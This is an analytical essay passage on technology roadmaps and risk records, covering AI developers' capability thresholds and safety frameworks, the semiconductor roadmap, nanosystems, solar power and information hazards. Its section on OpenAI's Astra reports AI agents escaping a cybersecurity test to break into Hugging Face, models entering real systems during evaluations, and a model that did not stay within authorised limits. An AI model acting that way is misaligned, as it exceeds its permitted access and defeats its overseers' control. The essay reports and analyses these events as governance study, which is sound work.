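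Once a standard existed, copying it cost almost nothing, and a few browser makers could deliver it to most of the public. The whole migration is still expensive. In 2024 the White House estimated that it would cost American civilian agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years, which is more than the Forum's research estimate for all six reactor systems. But agencies can spend that money gradually, and each one that finishes has protected its own data, while a reactor programme that spends half of what it needs may produce nothing usable.

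Governments could also create demand. An agency that stops buying old encryption gives suppliers a reason to replace it, even if other customers would never have asked them to. The Forum's members could have similarly guaranteed to buy electricity from the new reactors, but its roadmap covered only research and left commercial use to industry.

Encryption also met the conditions for judging a technology in advance, which few other cases do as fully. The closest case is probably the year 2000 computer problem, in which old programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Programmers knew what would go wrong and, unlike cryptographers, exactly when. They could also test their repairs by setting a computer's clock forward.

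Work on most dangers has only some of these advantages. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can test their screening against sequences they know are dangerous, but not against a new one nobody has recognised. Researchers can prepare vaccine factories before an outbreak, but they cannot test a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet. The safety of a new reactor depends on how its materials behave after years of intense radiation, which nobody can know until they have been exposed for that long.

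## Do AI developers' capability thresholds tie risks to safeguards?

They do, but developers decide for themselves when a model has reached a threshold, which safeguards are good enough and whether to change the rules. A frontier AI safety framework lists the abilities that would make a developer's models dangerous, the harm each could lead to and the safeguards the developer would then need. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the first one in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

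A framework of this kind contains much of the same information as the illustrative risk record for DNA synthesis. Older maps of AI progress, by contrast, showed how abilities might build on one another but included little about the safeguards each would require.

### Earlier maps of the path to advanced AI

In October 2009 a group of researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to human-level AI. Their paper, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), drew on child development and proposed seven test scenarios as milestones. For example, an AI would learn unfamiliar video games, function in a preschool, understand what it read and make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

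Progress on these has been very uneven. By 2026 language models could answer questions about long texts they had never seen and pass many university exams. Robots had tidied unfamiliar kitchens in demonstrations, but nobody could count on one to make coffee in any house it entered. Anyone who expected AI to master household tasks before university exams, as people do, would have been watching the wrong milestones.

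Ross Gruetzemacher's *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reviewed ways to draw such maps and proposed another, in which forecasters distil many expert judgements into a single map of technologies with probable dates. The method has no milestones of its own, so readers can't check it against events.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone came closest to building a safety tool in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds that warned miners of poisonous gas. They asked experts which abilities AI still lacked and had them draw arrows from each ability to those that depended on it. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good canary because its arrival suggests that several others will soon follow. On the map toward human-level AI, the two that stood out were flexible memory and a way of representing information that would let a system work with abstract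 symbols.

It is hard to say whether either canary, or early warning sign, has appeared. Models now solve algebra problems and write long programs, so they handle symbols well in practice, but researchers still dispute how they do it. Models can also work through very long documents and keep notes for later, yet most don't keep learning from experience as a person does. A government can use Cremer and Whittlestone's method to tell when to pay attention, but it would still have to work out which safeguards to prepare.

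### Two thresholds as risk records

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out its thresholds in a table with three columns: the capability, what Anthropic plans to do about it, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each kind of danger. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

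Here is one threshold from each company, rearranged as a risk record.

| Field | Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapon | OpenAI: Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gives significant help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and works out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step |
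| Harm | A weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Severe attacks, for example on military or industrial systems |
| Who could cause it | Individuals or small groups, using the product or a stolen copy | A malicious user, a thief or the model itself |
| Mitigation | Filters on what the model reads and writes, limits on access, constant testing and protection against theft | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
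| When it applies | Now | During development and before deployment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leaders, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |

Neither threshold includes a likelihood. Anthropic addresses likelihood in separate Risk Reports, published every three to six months, which estimate the risk that remains after mitigation.

Anthropic's entry is the more specific of the two because it describes existing safeguards, which the company activated in May 2025 as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company expects to keep meeting its own industry-wide standard at this threshold but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who adapt.

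At the next threshold, where a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new kind of weapon, Anthropic commits to less than it recommends. It recommends that developers make theft or misuse unlikely to succeed even when well-funded teams attempt it, which would probably mean security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses, along with advice to policymakers. Readers can therefore see that a mitigation is missing, and showing such gaps is one of the main purposes of a risk record.

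OpenAI's entry is less specific. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, partly because it covers the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But the newsletter complained that OpenAI didn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two readers could disagree by a factor of a hundred about what "sufficiently minimize" allows.

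### Knowing when a model has crossed the line

A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model reaches it. Anthropic (2026), explaining its latest rewrite, admitted that this had been much harder than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

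Anthropic added the safeguards despite the uncertainty, which is sensible for one company when the safeguards are affordable. But a precaution taken under uncertainty is much less likely to persuade rivals or governments to act, as Anthropic had hoped a crossed threshold would.

The threshold for automated research is even harder to define. Anthropic considers a model to have reached it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold reached if AI progress has doubled in speed, or soon will, plausibly because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further.

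Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple their computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which together equal a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in computing power. At double the rate, a year's progress would equal a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, rather than an 18-fold one.

In July 2026 Anthropic changed the definition to cover another case. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain to a factor of 3, but AI researchers bring it back to 9. AI has then doubled what the rate of progress would have been. Anthropic would still say the model has not reached the threshold, because the overall pace is no faster than before and may stay constant.

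This is reasonable if the worry is runaway acceleration, but it makes a threshold for models depend partly on the supply of chips. A rival who stole the model and had plenty of chips might achieve the acceleration that Anthropic did not.

### What Anthropic removed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 was the last version to include that pledge. Version 3.0 replaced it with promises that depend on what other developers do:

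- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that reaches the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
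- If a competitor adopts a much better mitigation that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when careless rivals are close behind, which may well be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic argues that a pause would do little good in that case, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

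Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose two careless developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a third, careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance. Suppose also that if the third continues, its safety research lowers each of the other two risks by a tenth. Continuing is then slightly safer, with a total risk of about 1.9 per cent (2 × 0.9 + 0.1), against 2 per cent if it pauses. But if the careful developer's own risk is also 1 per cent, the total is about 2.8 per cent if it continues, and pausing is safer.

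The argument therefore depends on the developer's own risk being small. The old pledge applied when Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, which is when its risk is least likely to be small. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses.

Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. He says the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

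Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, anticipated such objections in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post giving his own views. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He says people took the old pledge to be firmer than it was. GovAI thinks that, on balance, a company should be honest about its limits rather than keep promises it won't follow in practice, but adds that the effect of the change depends on how Anthropic and its competitors behave.

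Karnofsky's reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke a binding promise, but it is a weaker answer to Mowshowitz's complaint that the new text rules out too little. In the policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the list does not cover. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is right, which a company can do without a policy.

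### What the Frontier Safety Roadmap commits Anthropic to

The same rewrite introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic has to maintain it, publish a redacted version, and share the unredacted version with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also has to report whether it met each goal, and explain changes and failures in its Risk Reports.

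Anthropic describes these as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". It does not have to achieve them and can change them, though it says it will try not to make goals easier just because it couldn't reach them. It hopes public deadlines will make its departments cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial projects.

This is a roadmap in the ordinary sense because most of its goals have dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the old versions, so readers can compare the February 2026 plan with what the company says happened.

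| Goal, as set in February 2026 | Target date | Result, as Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no new goal followed |
| Start unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Announced as complete on 2 April |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
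| Build an internal system that matches outside testers at finding weaknesses in the weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

In the last and most impressive result, Anthropic compared its automated system with the best entries from people it had offered rewards to. They were compared on eight test questions for each of three generations of filters, or 24 cases in total. The system won 23 and tied one, and it took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had said in advance what would count as success, which makes the claim easier to check, but it also ran the test and graded the results. It planned to publish a fuller account.

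Anthropic says it updated the public version of Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, and built the constitution into its regular alignment tests. It also says it tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. A new check of the training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. Anthropic retired its alignment goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. The Anthropic Roadmap of October 2026 therefore had no dated goal for alignment, although a misaligned model is one of the dangers its thresholds describe.

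The dates also allow a rough comparison of when the risks and safeguards might arrive. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have finished most of the Roadmap's goals by then, but the broadest security goal, a list of improvements meant to protect models against theft and tampering, has a target of July 2027. If automation comes at the earliest date, there could be several months of vulnerability. Partial progress on security would shorten that period, and automation may well come later. The policy does not require Anthropic to slow research to close the gap unless one of the conditions about competitors applies.

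Mowshowitz finds the Roadmap mostly very high-level, with some good details. Those details have at least let outsiders see a change of priority. In May, Anthropic postponed the target date for one stage of a project on isolated computer networks from mid-May to the end of September, because it wanted the staff to work on general security improvements first. It said it expected this order to make its models safer sooner. A dependency map should inform this kind of decision, but Anthropic published only its conclusion.

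### Astra and the Critical threshold

Two events in the summer of 2026 tested OpenAI's framework. In July, a group of its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Separately, in early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity.

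OpenAI's framework ties its Critical capability threshold to safeguards, at least in outline. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The 2025 text also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI halted only some of its training and research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on models meant for deployment. It kept its largest planned run of such training on hold, along with a significant number of research projects on Astra and cybersecurity. It also made a new kind of close monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20 per cent to their computing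 cost.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence on Astra as reasons. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level.

Two days later OpenAI began to release it as GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organisations and then more widely. This was consistent with the framework, which allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full abilities in that area.

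OpenAI deserves some credit for acting in August, before it was sure. But much depended on the date of the designation. For most of August, OpenAI thought only that Astra might be Critical, so the strictest rules did not clearly apply. By the time it was confident, it was also ready to describe the safeguards and release the model. There is no evidence that OpenAI timed the announcement this way on purpose, but the possibility can't be ruled out when the company judges both the model's capability and its safeguards. A rule that treated a model as Critical whenever the company could not rule that out would have removed the problem.

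The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. Most of the framework's safeguards were organised around deployment, but the agents did their damage during a test. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had also got into real systems during evaluations. Both companies had documented the danger of models with strong cyber capabilities, but the stage they had described least well was testing, when a model first uses an ability that nobody has yet measured.

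OpenAI held back further models that autumn. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back and had paused some internal training. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

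These rules tie safeguards to stages of a model's life as well as to its abilities, which fits the July attack much better. OpenAI says they slow its releases. It is unclear whether the rules will last, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework and had apparently not published a finished version by mid-November. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* said the bigger test was whether the next version would make the emergency measures permanent.

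### How close this comes to a map

Anthropic calls its table a "capabilities-to-mitigations map", which is a fair description for individual risks. The entries list a capability, a harm and a response, and cover safeguards in more detail than most technology trees do.

The table shows very few dependencies. It does not show what researchers must discover before developers can protect a model against a hostile state, or which of those discoveries would also help with other thresholds. According to Anthropic, RAND considers the highest of its own security levels "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. The policy uses this assessment to explain why one company can't promise more. A technology tree would show the prerequisites for that security level, and a funder could ask which of them was holding up the rest.

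The threshold for automated research is a partial exception. Anthropic warns that faster AI research could make all the other listed threats develop very quickly, so a roadmap could show an arrow from automated research to each of them. Cremer and Whittlestone would call automated research a canary. This gives a funder a reason to support protections against automated research early, but it doesn't show which protection to start with.

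The other difference from most public technology trees is that each entry here has an owner who can act on it, but the same owner writes the entry, measures the model and grades the result. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. Under another change that month, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that this does not raise the overall level of risk, which OpenAI would itself judge.

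Even the people responsible can be hard to identify from outside a company. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

Some of Anthropic's revisions have strengthened outside checks. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. But the policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. A third party reviews each year whether the company followed its procedures, but does not assess whether its models were safe.

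Anthropic agrees that outsiders should have more power. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. In its October Roadmap, Anthropic also promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would pay them and what they would be allowed to see.

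## Do roadmaps change what gets built, including the dangerous parts?

Roadmaps can change what gets built when their readers already have money and a reason to build. The best-documented case is the roadmap that chipmakers shared from the 1990s, which helped them introduce new generations of chips more quickly. The evidence that a roadmap can bring money to a neglected technology is much weaker. When some people in the chip industry later wanted to slow down, the shared roadmap did not bring about a slowdown. People who want to build dangerous technologies can also learn from a public roadmap, so its makers have to decide how much to publish.

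### How chipmakers shared a timetable

A chip factory needs many machines and materials that all work at the same scale. A company that develops a machine to print finer lines will struggle to sell it until someone sells a coating that can record them, and a delay in the coating holds up everyone else too. Each supplier therefore needs to know when the others will be ready.

In the late 1980s the US government and American chipmakers set up SEMATECH, a research consortium, because American firms were rapidly losing ground to Japanese ones. The Defense Department paid half of SEMATECH's annual budget of $200 million, according to *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009). In 1992 William Spencer took over SEMATECH and set out to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology (called "nodes") from three years to two.

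The roadmap was central to this plan. Chipmakers and their suppliers worked out which technologies the next nodes would need and when each had to be ready. They then put more research into likely "showstoppers", missing technologies that could delay the whole schedule. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from industry, universities and government took part, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). Many of them worked for the companies that would carry out the plan.

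The 1994 edition still assumed three years between nodes. The next node arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition planned for two-year intervals from then on. Over 12 years, a three-year cycle produces four new nodes and a two-year cycle produces six. If each node halves the cost of a transistor, the cost falls to a sixteenth after four nodes and a sixty-fourth after six.

The roadmap also changed what academics studied. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a doctoral study based on archives and interviews, describes how the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which funds university research, reorganised its work to match the chapters of the 1994 roadmap. Academics began to cite problems from the roadmap when they applied for grants. This is good evidence that a roadmap can redirect research. But this one pulled academics toward the industry's most pressing short-term problems just as companies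 were cutting back their own long-term laboratories, though it did call for research into entirely new devices in a section titled "Needs Not Addressed".

### A prediction that companies worked to keep true

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later changed the interval to two years, and people called the trend Moore's law. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers and companies worked to keep it going to avoid falling behind their competitors.

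Flamm explains that before there was a roadmap, companies planned around Moore's timetable because they believed all their competitors would follow it, even though doing so did not necessarily earn them the most money. The roadmap turned this shared expectation into a detailed, faster schedule.

The same expectation makes it hard to slow down. Suppose two chipmakers would each earn $5 billion a year if both introduced a node every three years, and $4 billion if both did so every two years. If only one moves to the two-year pace, it earns $6 billion and the other earns $1 billion. Each company earns more by moving fast, whatever the other does, so both speed up and earn $4 billion instead of $5 billion.

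Flamm reports repeated calls to slow the two-year cycle to improve profits. Later editions of the roadmap scheduled a return to three years, but companies mostly kept to the faster pace. This suggests that a roadmap may fail to delay a dangerous technology. The evidence is not decisive, because the people calling for a slowdown wanted higher profits rather than safety, and no government was enforcing one. But a plan to delay a dangerous technology would face the same incentives unless it changed what a company gained by moving faster than the others.

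The roadmap also served some companies better than others. Intel could keep up with Moore's law only if other firms developed the necessary materials and equipment. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore and his closest associates established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation, and that managing them skilfully helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. A funder who relies on an industry's roadmap should therefore ask which companies it favours.

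### How much difference the chip roadmap made

Flamm tried to measure the effect of the faster schedule on prices. After adjusting for quality, he found that microprocessor prices fell by about 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by about 62 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999. Using a model of manufacturing costs, he attributed roughly half of the decline to cheaper manufacturing and the rest to better designs and other causes. He attributed between a sixth and a third of the manufacturing half, or about 8 to 17 per cent of the total decline, to the change from a three-year schedule to a two-year one.

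Flamm thinks this understates the importance of manufacturing, because smaller transistors can also make a chip faster. But it probably overstates what the roadmap did by itself because, as he acknowledges, growing global competition also gave companies a reason to hurry. He is also not a detached observer, since he was one of the American officials who encouraged SEMATECH to work with foreign companies.

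Khan compared the roadmaps' projections with the chips companies later made. The critical part of the transistor shrank faster than every edition had projected. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, fell far short. The 2003 edition projected that it would rise from about 3 gigahertz that year to 53 gigahertz in 2018. It levelled off in the mid-2000s, even though every supplier could see the target, because faster chips used too much power and produced too much heat. Companies began putting several processors on one chip instead.

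A third study, *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (Schaller, 2001), examines the roadmap's origins and evolution and concludes that it was one important element of a broader industrial arrangement. This fits the other evidence, but the roadmap's own contribution is hard to isolate because SEMATECH, government money and competition all pushed in the same direction.

All three studies cover one industry, and a very successful one. A stronger test would compare technologies that researchers put on a roadmap with similar ones they left off, or follow several industries that began roadmaps at different times. Ilevbare's trials of risk-aware roadmapping covered more companies but didn't test whether the companies' later projects turned out better.

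### Why the series ended and what replaced it

In 1998 the American roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, sponsored by industry associations in several countries. Over the following years, fewer companies could afford the newest factories. Khan cites industry figures showing that 29 companies had leading-edge factories in 2001 and only 8 did in 2015. With so few left, they probably had less need for a public document to coordinate their plans. They were also making chips for a wider range of products, so a single measure of progress suited them less.

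*The chips are down for Moore's law* (*Nature*, February 2016) reported that the chip industry would soon abandon its pursuit of Moore's law. That July, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) announced the roadmap's final edition. The roadmap's makers expected traditional transistor shrinking to reach an economic limit in 2021, according to HPCwire, but insisted that Moore's law would continue for some time.

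The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, had already started a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), in May 2016. IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* lists editions up to a 2025 update. The roadmap looks 15 years ahead and covers whole computing systems as well as the devices inside them. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* describes it as "a set of predictions" intended to help researchers, manufacturers and suppliers coordinate. Tom Conte, one of its leaders, told the trade publication Gazettabyte that success would mean making a good prediction and identifying what stood in the way. By that standard, the IRDS is closer to a forecast than the 1990s timetable was. Conte also said it had no Chinese contributors yet, although China was putting a huge effort into making its own chips.

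Gargini, who chairs the successor roadmap, claims more influence for it. His *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023) says that planners of America's National Semiconductor Technology Center adopted his group's proposals for how to organise the centre and which technologies it should work on. If he is right, the roadmap influenced a government plan, but the plan still depended on politics. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department moved to take back about $7.4 billion from the non-profit that was supposed to run the centre.

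### A roadmap without an industry behind it

Productive nanosystems are molecular-scale machines that would build things with atomic precision. The assembler, Bostrom's main example of a dangerous technology in 2002, would be an advanced version. In 2005, the Foresight Nanotech Institute (now the Foresight Institute) began a roadmap toward productive nanosystems with Battelle, a research organisation that manages several US national laboratories.

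More than 70 scientists, theorists and business leaders worked over three years on Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), according to KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology Roadmap officially released* (2008). National laboratories hosted three of the workshops, as Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology roadmap for productive nanosystems now available* (2007) reported, and the Waitt Family Foundation and Sun Microsystems provided money.

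Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Nanotechnology roadmap for atomically-precise manufacturing* describes a "vision gap" that the roadmap's makers hoped to close by suggesting small steps from existing techniques to large-scale manufacturing with atomic precision. When they launched the project, they said the roadmap would serve as a basis for research and commercial plans. *Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2005) lists its audience as governments, companies, research institutions, investors, economic development organisations, policy professionals, educators and the media. Few of these readers had any obligation to act on the roadmap.

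Foresight Nanotech Institute (2008) reports that, at the roadmap's formal release, the director of a materials research institute in Singapore said it would benefit Singaporean research. Endorsements like this show that informed people thought the roadmap might be useful, but a funder would need to know whether any of those people later changed a budget.

The US Department of Energy held a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing in 2015 and later funded some projects, but this does not show that the roadmap caused the spending. Chemists have also become much better at designing proteins and folding DNA into chosen shapes, which are both ways of arranging atoms precisely. But both fields existed before the roadmap, and researchers had other reasons to develop them, particularly in medicine. By 2026, nobody had built a general-purpose assembler.

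A commentary on the launch, also titled *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), said that the nanosystems roadmap, unlike the chip roadmap, was partly a snapshot of current research and partly a first attempt to plot directions for further research. Chipmakers could improve a product they already sold and use the revenue from each node to fund the next. Nanosystems researchers had no comparable product, so somebody had to fund each step before it earned anything.

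Foresight and Battelle published a detailed roadmap toward a technology that Bostrom considered extremely dangerous, and nearly 19 years later nobody has developed it. Publishing a roadmap evidently doesn't lead to a dangerous technology being built when the technology is very hard to develop and few people are funding it. A cheap biological technique could be different, because a single laboratory might be able to follow the roadmap.

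### Solar power and the money behind it

Solar power makes it easier to separate the effect of a roadmap from that of money. If the price of modules falls 20 per cent each time the cumulative total shipped doubles, manufacturers have to raise that total to about 8.6 times its starting level, a little over three doublings, to halve the price.

If buyers double the total bought so far every three years, the price halves in about nine years, but if they double it only every ten years, halving the price takes 31. The engineers might use the same roadmap in both cases, but the price falls much faster when people buy faster.

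Governments paid for many of those early purchases. In 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed people who installed solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Manufacturers could count on customers, so they could build larger factories and improve their methods, and cheaper panels attracted more customers. The 20 per cent figure doesn't show exactly how much of the fall the purchases caused, since lower prices also increase sales. Sandberg lists several explanations for these curves, including workforce experience, better designs and standard parts. He adds that people may sometimes see such curves because they study only the technologies that survived.

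The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published a roadmap in 2010 that put worldwide solar panel capacity at roughly 200 gigawatts by 2020 and 900 by 2030. The world had over 700 gigawatts in 2020 and passed 900 by the end of 2022. The agency's main energy scenarios were also too low for years, repeatedly showing annual solar installations levelling off while the actual number kept rising.

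The agency did not present its scenarios as forecasts, and a scenario that assumes current policies will look wrong if governments adopt stronger ones. Its roadmap may also have encouraged some of those policies. But Germany's purchase guarantee came ten years before the roadmap, and by 2020 the industry had grown more than three times as much as the growth laid out in the roadmap, so the roadmap can't have determined how fast it grew. A guaranteed purchase may do more than a better roadmap for a protective technology that engineers already know how to make.

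### Have newer maps moved any grants?

Foresight hopes its technology trees will show funders which projects to speed up. Convergent Research, which Marblestone co-founded, has a similar hope for its Gap Map, published in 2025. The Gap Map lists bottlenecks across many fields of science, along with tools or datasets that might remove them.

The clearest evidence that such a map had redirected money would be a grant whose funder cited the map as a reason for making it. Neither organisation appears to have published a list of such grants. The Future of Life Institute's grant for Foresight's AI tree paid for the map itself, so it doesn't show that anyone later funded a solution because it was on the tree.

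Other grants can't be clearly attributed to a roadmap. Foresight funds work on AI security and safe multi-agent systems, both subjects on its AI tree, but it was funding such work before it launched the tree in 2025, so the tree can't explain why the funding started. Similarly, Convergent Research had helped to set up several research teams before it published the Gap Map. The same thinking may have produced both the teams and the map.

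A mapmaker could collect better evidence with little effort. Before publishing a new branch, the mapmaker could record what the field's main funders were supporting, then ask them two years later what had changed and why. The mapmaker could also leave a few equally promising projects, chosen at random, off the first edition for comparison. If the listed projects attracted no more money than the omitted ones, the map probably had little effect on funding. Leaving projects off might keep something useful hidden for two years, but the mapmaker would learn whether the rest of the work was worthwhile.

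### What a public map gives away

In a 2022 article, Duettmann presented faster progress as the main benefit of technology trees and making risks visible as another. If she is right that the trees speed up progress, they also call for caution, because speeding up a shared prerequisite can lengthen the period of vulnerability. Showing a risk on a tree reduces it only if somebody responds. A company looking for its next product can use the same tree as a regulator looking for hazards, and the company may act on it much sooner.

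Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. The risk can come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, from a general idea, or from drawing attention to an idea that is already public. A technology tree usually contains little detailed data, but it contains many ideas, and its purpose is to draw attention to the important ones. Marking a bottleneck on a dangerous branch can therefore help an attacker choose what to work on as well as help defenders decide where to intervene.

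In one documented case, drawing attention to a dangerous technology encouraged a group to pursue it. In 1999 the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in a memo that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly said they were easy to make. Al-Qaeda then began a small programme. As far as anyone knows, it never produced a working biological weapon, so attention alone was not enough. A roadmap that also listed the missing steps and the people working on them would have helped the group more.

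The harm a roadmap does depends on what its readers would have found out without it. A government with a large weapons programme can probably write its own. A small group may not know which of a thousand papers matter, so a good roadmap could save it years. AI systems that can search and summarise those papers narrow the gap between small groups and governments, because they make it easier for anyone to write a rough roadmap. They also make it less useful to leave out something that is easy to work out from published research.

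The decision to publish is subject to the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups have each worked out the same dangerous branch of a roadmap, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent. The groups can lower this chance by talking to one another first and by giving weight to the fact that others have the same information and have kept it private.

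### When one willing funder is enough

Sandberg points out that the same logic helps protective projects, because each needs only one funder to say yes. A public map lets more funders consider them.

Whether this outweighs the danger depends on how many readers there are on each side and how much the map changes their behaviour. As an invented example, suppose 20 funders each have a 5 per cent chance of paying for a neglected defence this year, and 20 other groups each have a 1 per cent chance of starting work on the dangerous part. Suppose also that everyone decides independently and that reading the map doubles a reader's chance of acting.

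| Who reads the map | Chance that somebody funds the defence | Chance that somebody starts on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64% | 18% |
| Everybody | 88% | 33% |
| Three trusted funders | 70% | 18% |

Publishing the roadmap adds 24 percentage points to the chance that the defence gets built and 15 to the chance that the dangerous technology does. The result could be good or terrible, depending on how well the defence works and how much harm the dangerous technology would do.

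The trade-off is worse if the defence is already popular with funders. If each funder has a 15 per cent chance of paying for it without the map, the chance that at least one does is already 96 per cent. The map can add only about 4 points to that, while it still raises the chance of the danger by 15 points. A public map is therefore most useful when it draws attention to a defence that almost nobody is funding.

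Sandberg's argument also requires that one funder can afford the project. A single funder may be able to afford a better method for screening DNA orders, but can rarely afford a reactor or enough vaccine factories to supply the world. A single funder can also be wrong about what is protective. If 19 funders think that brain emulation would do more harm than good and one disagrees, that one can still pay for it. Having many funders makes it more likely that somebody will support a good project, but also that somebody will support a bad one that looks good.

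### What it costs to leave things out

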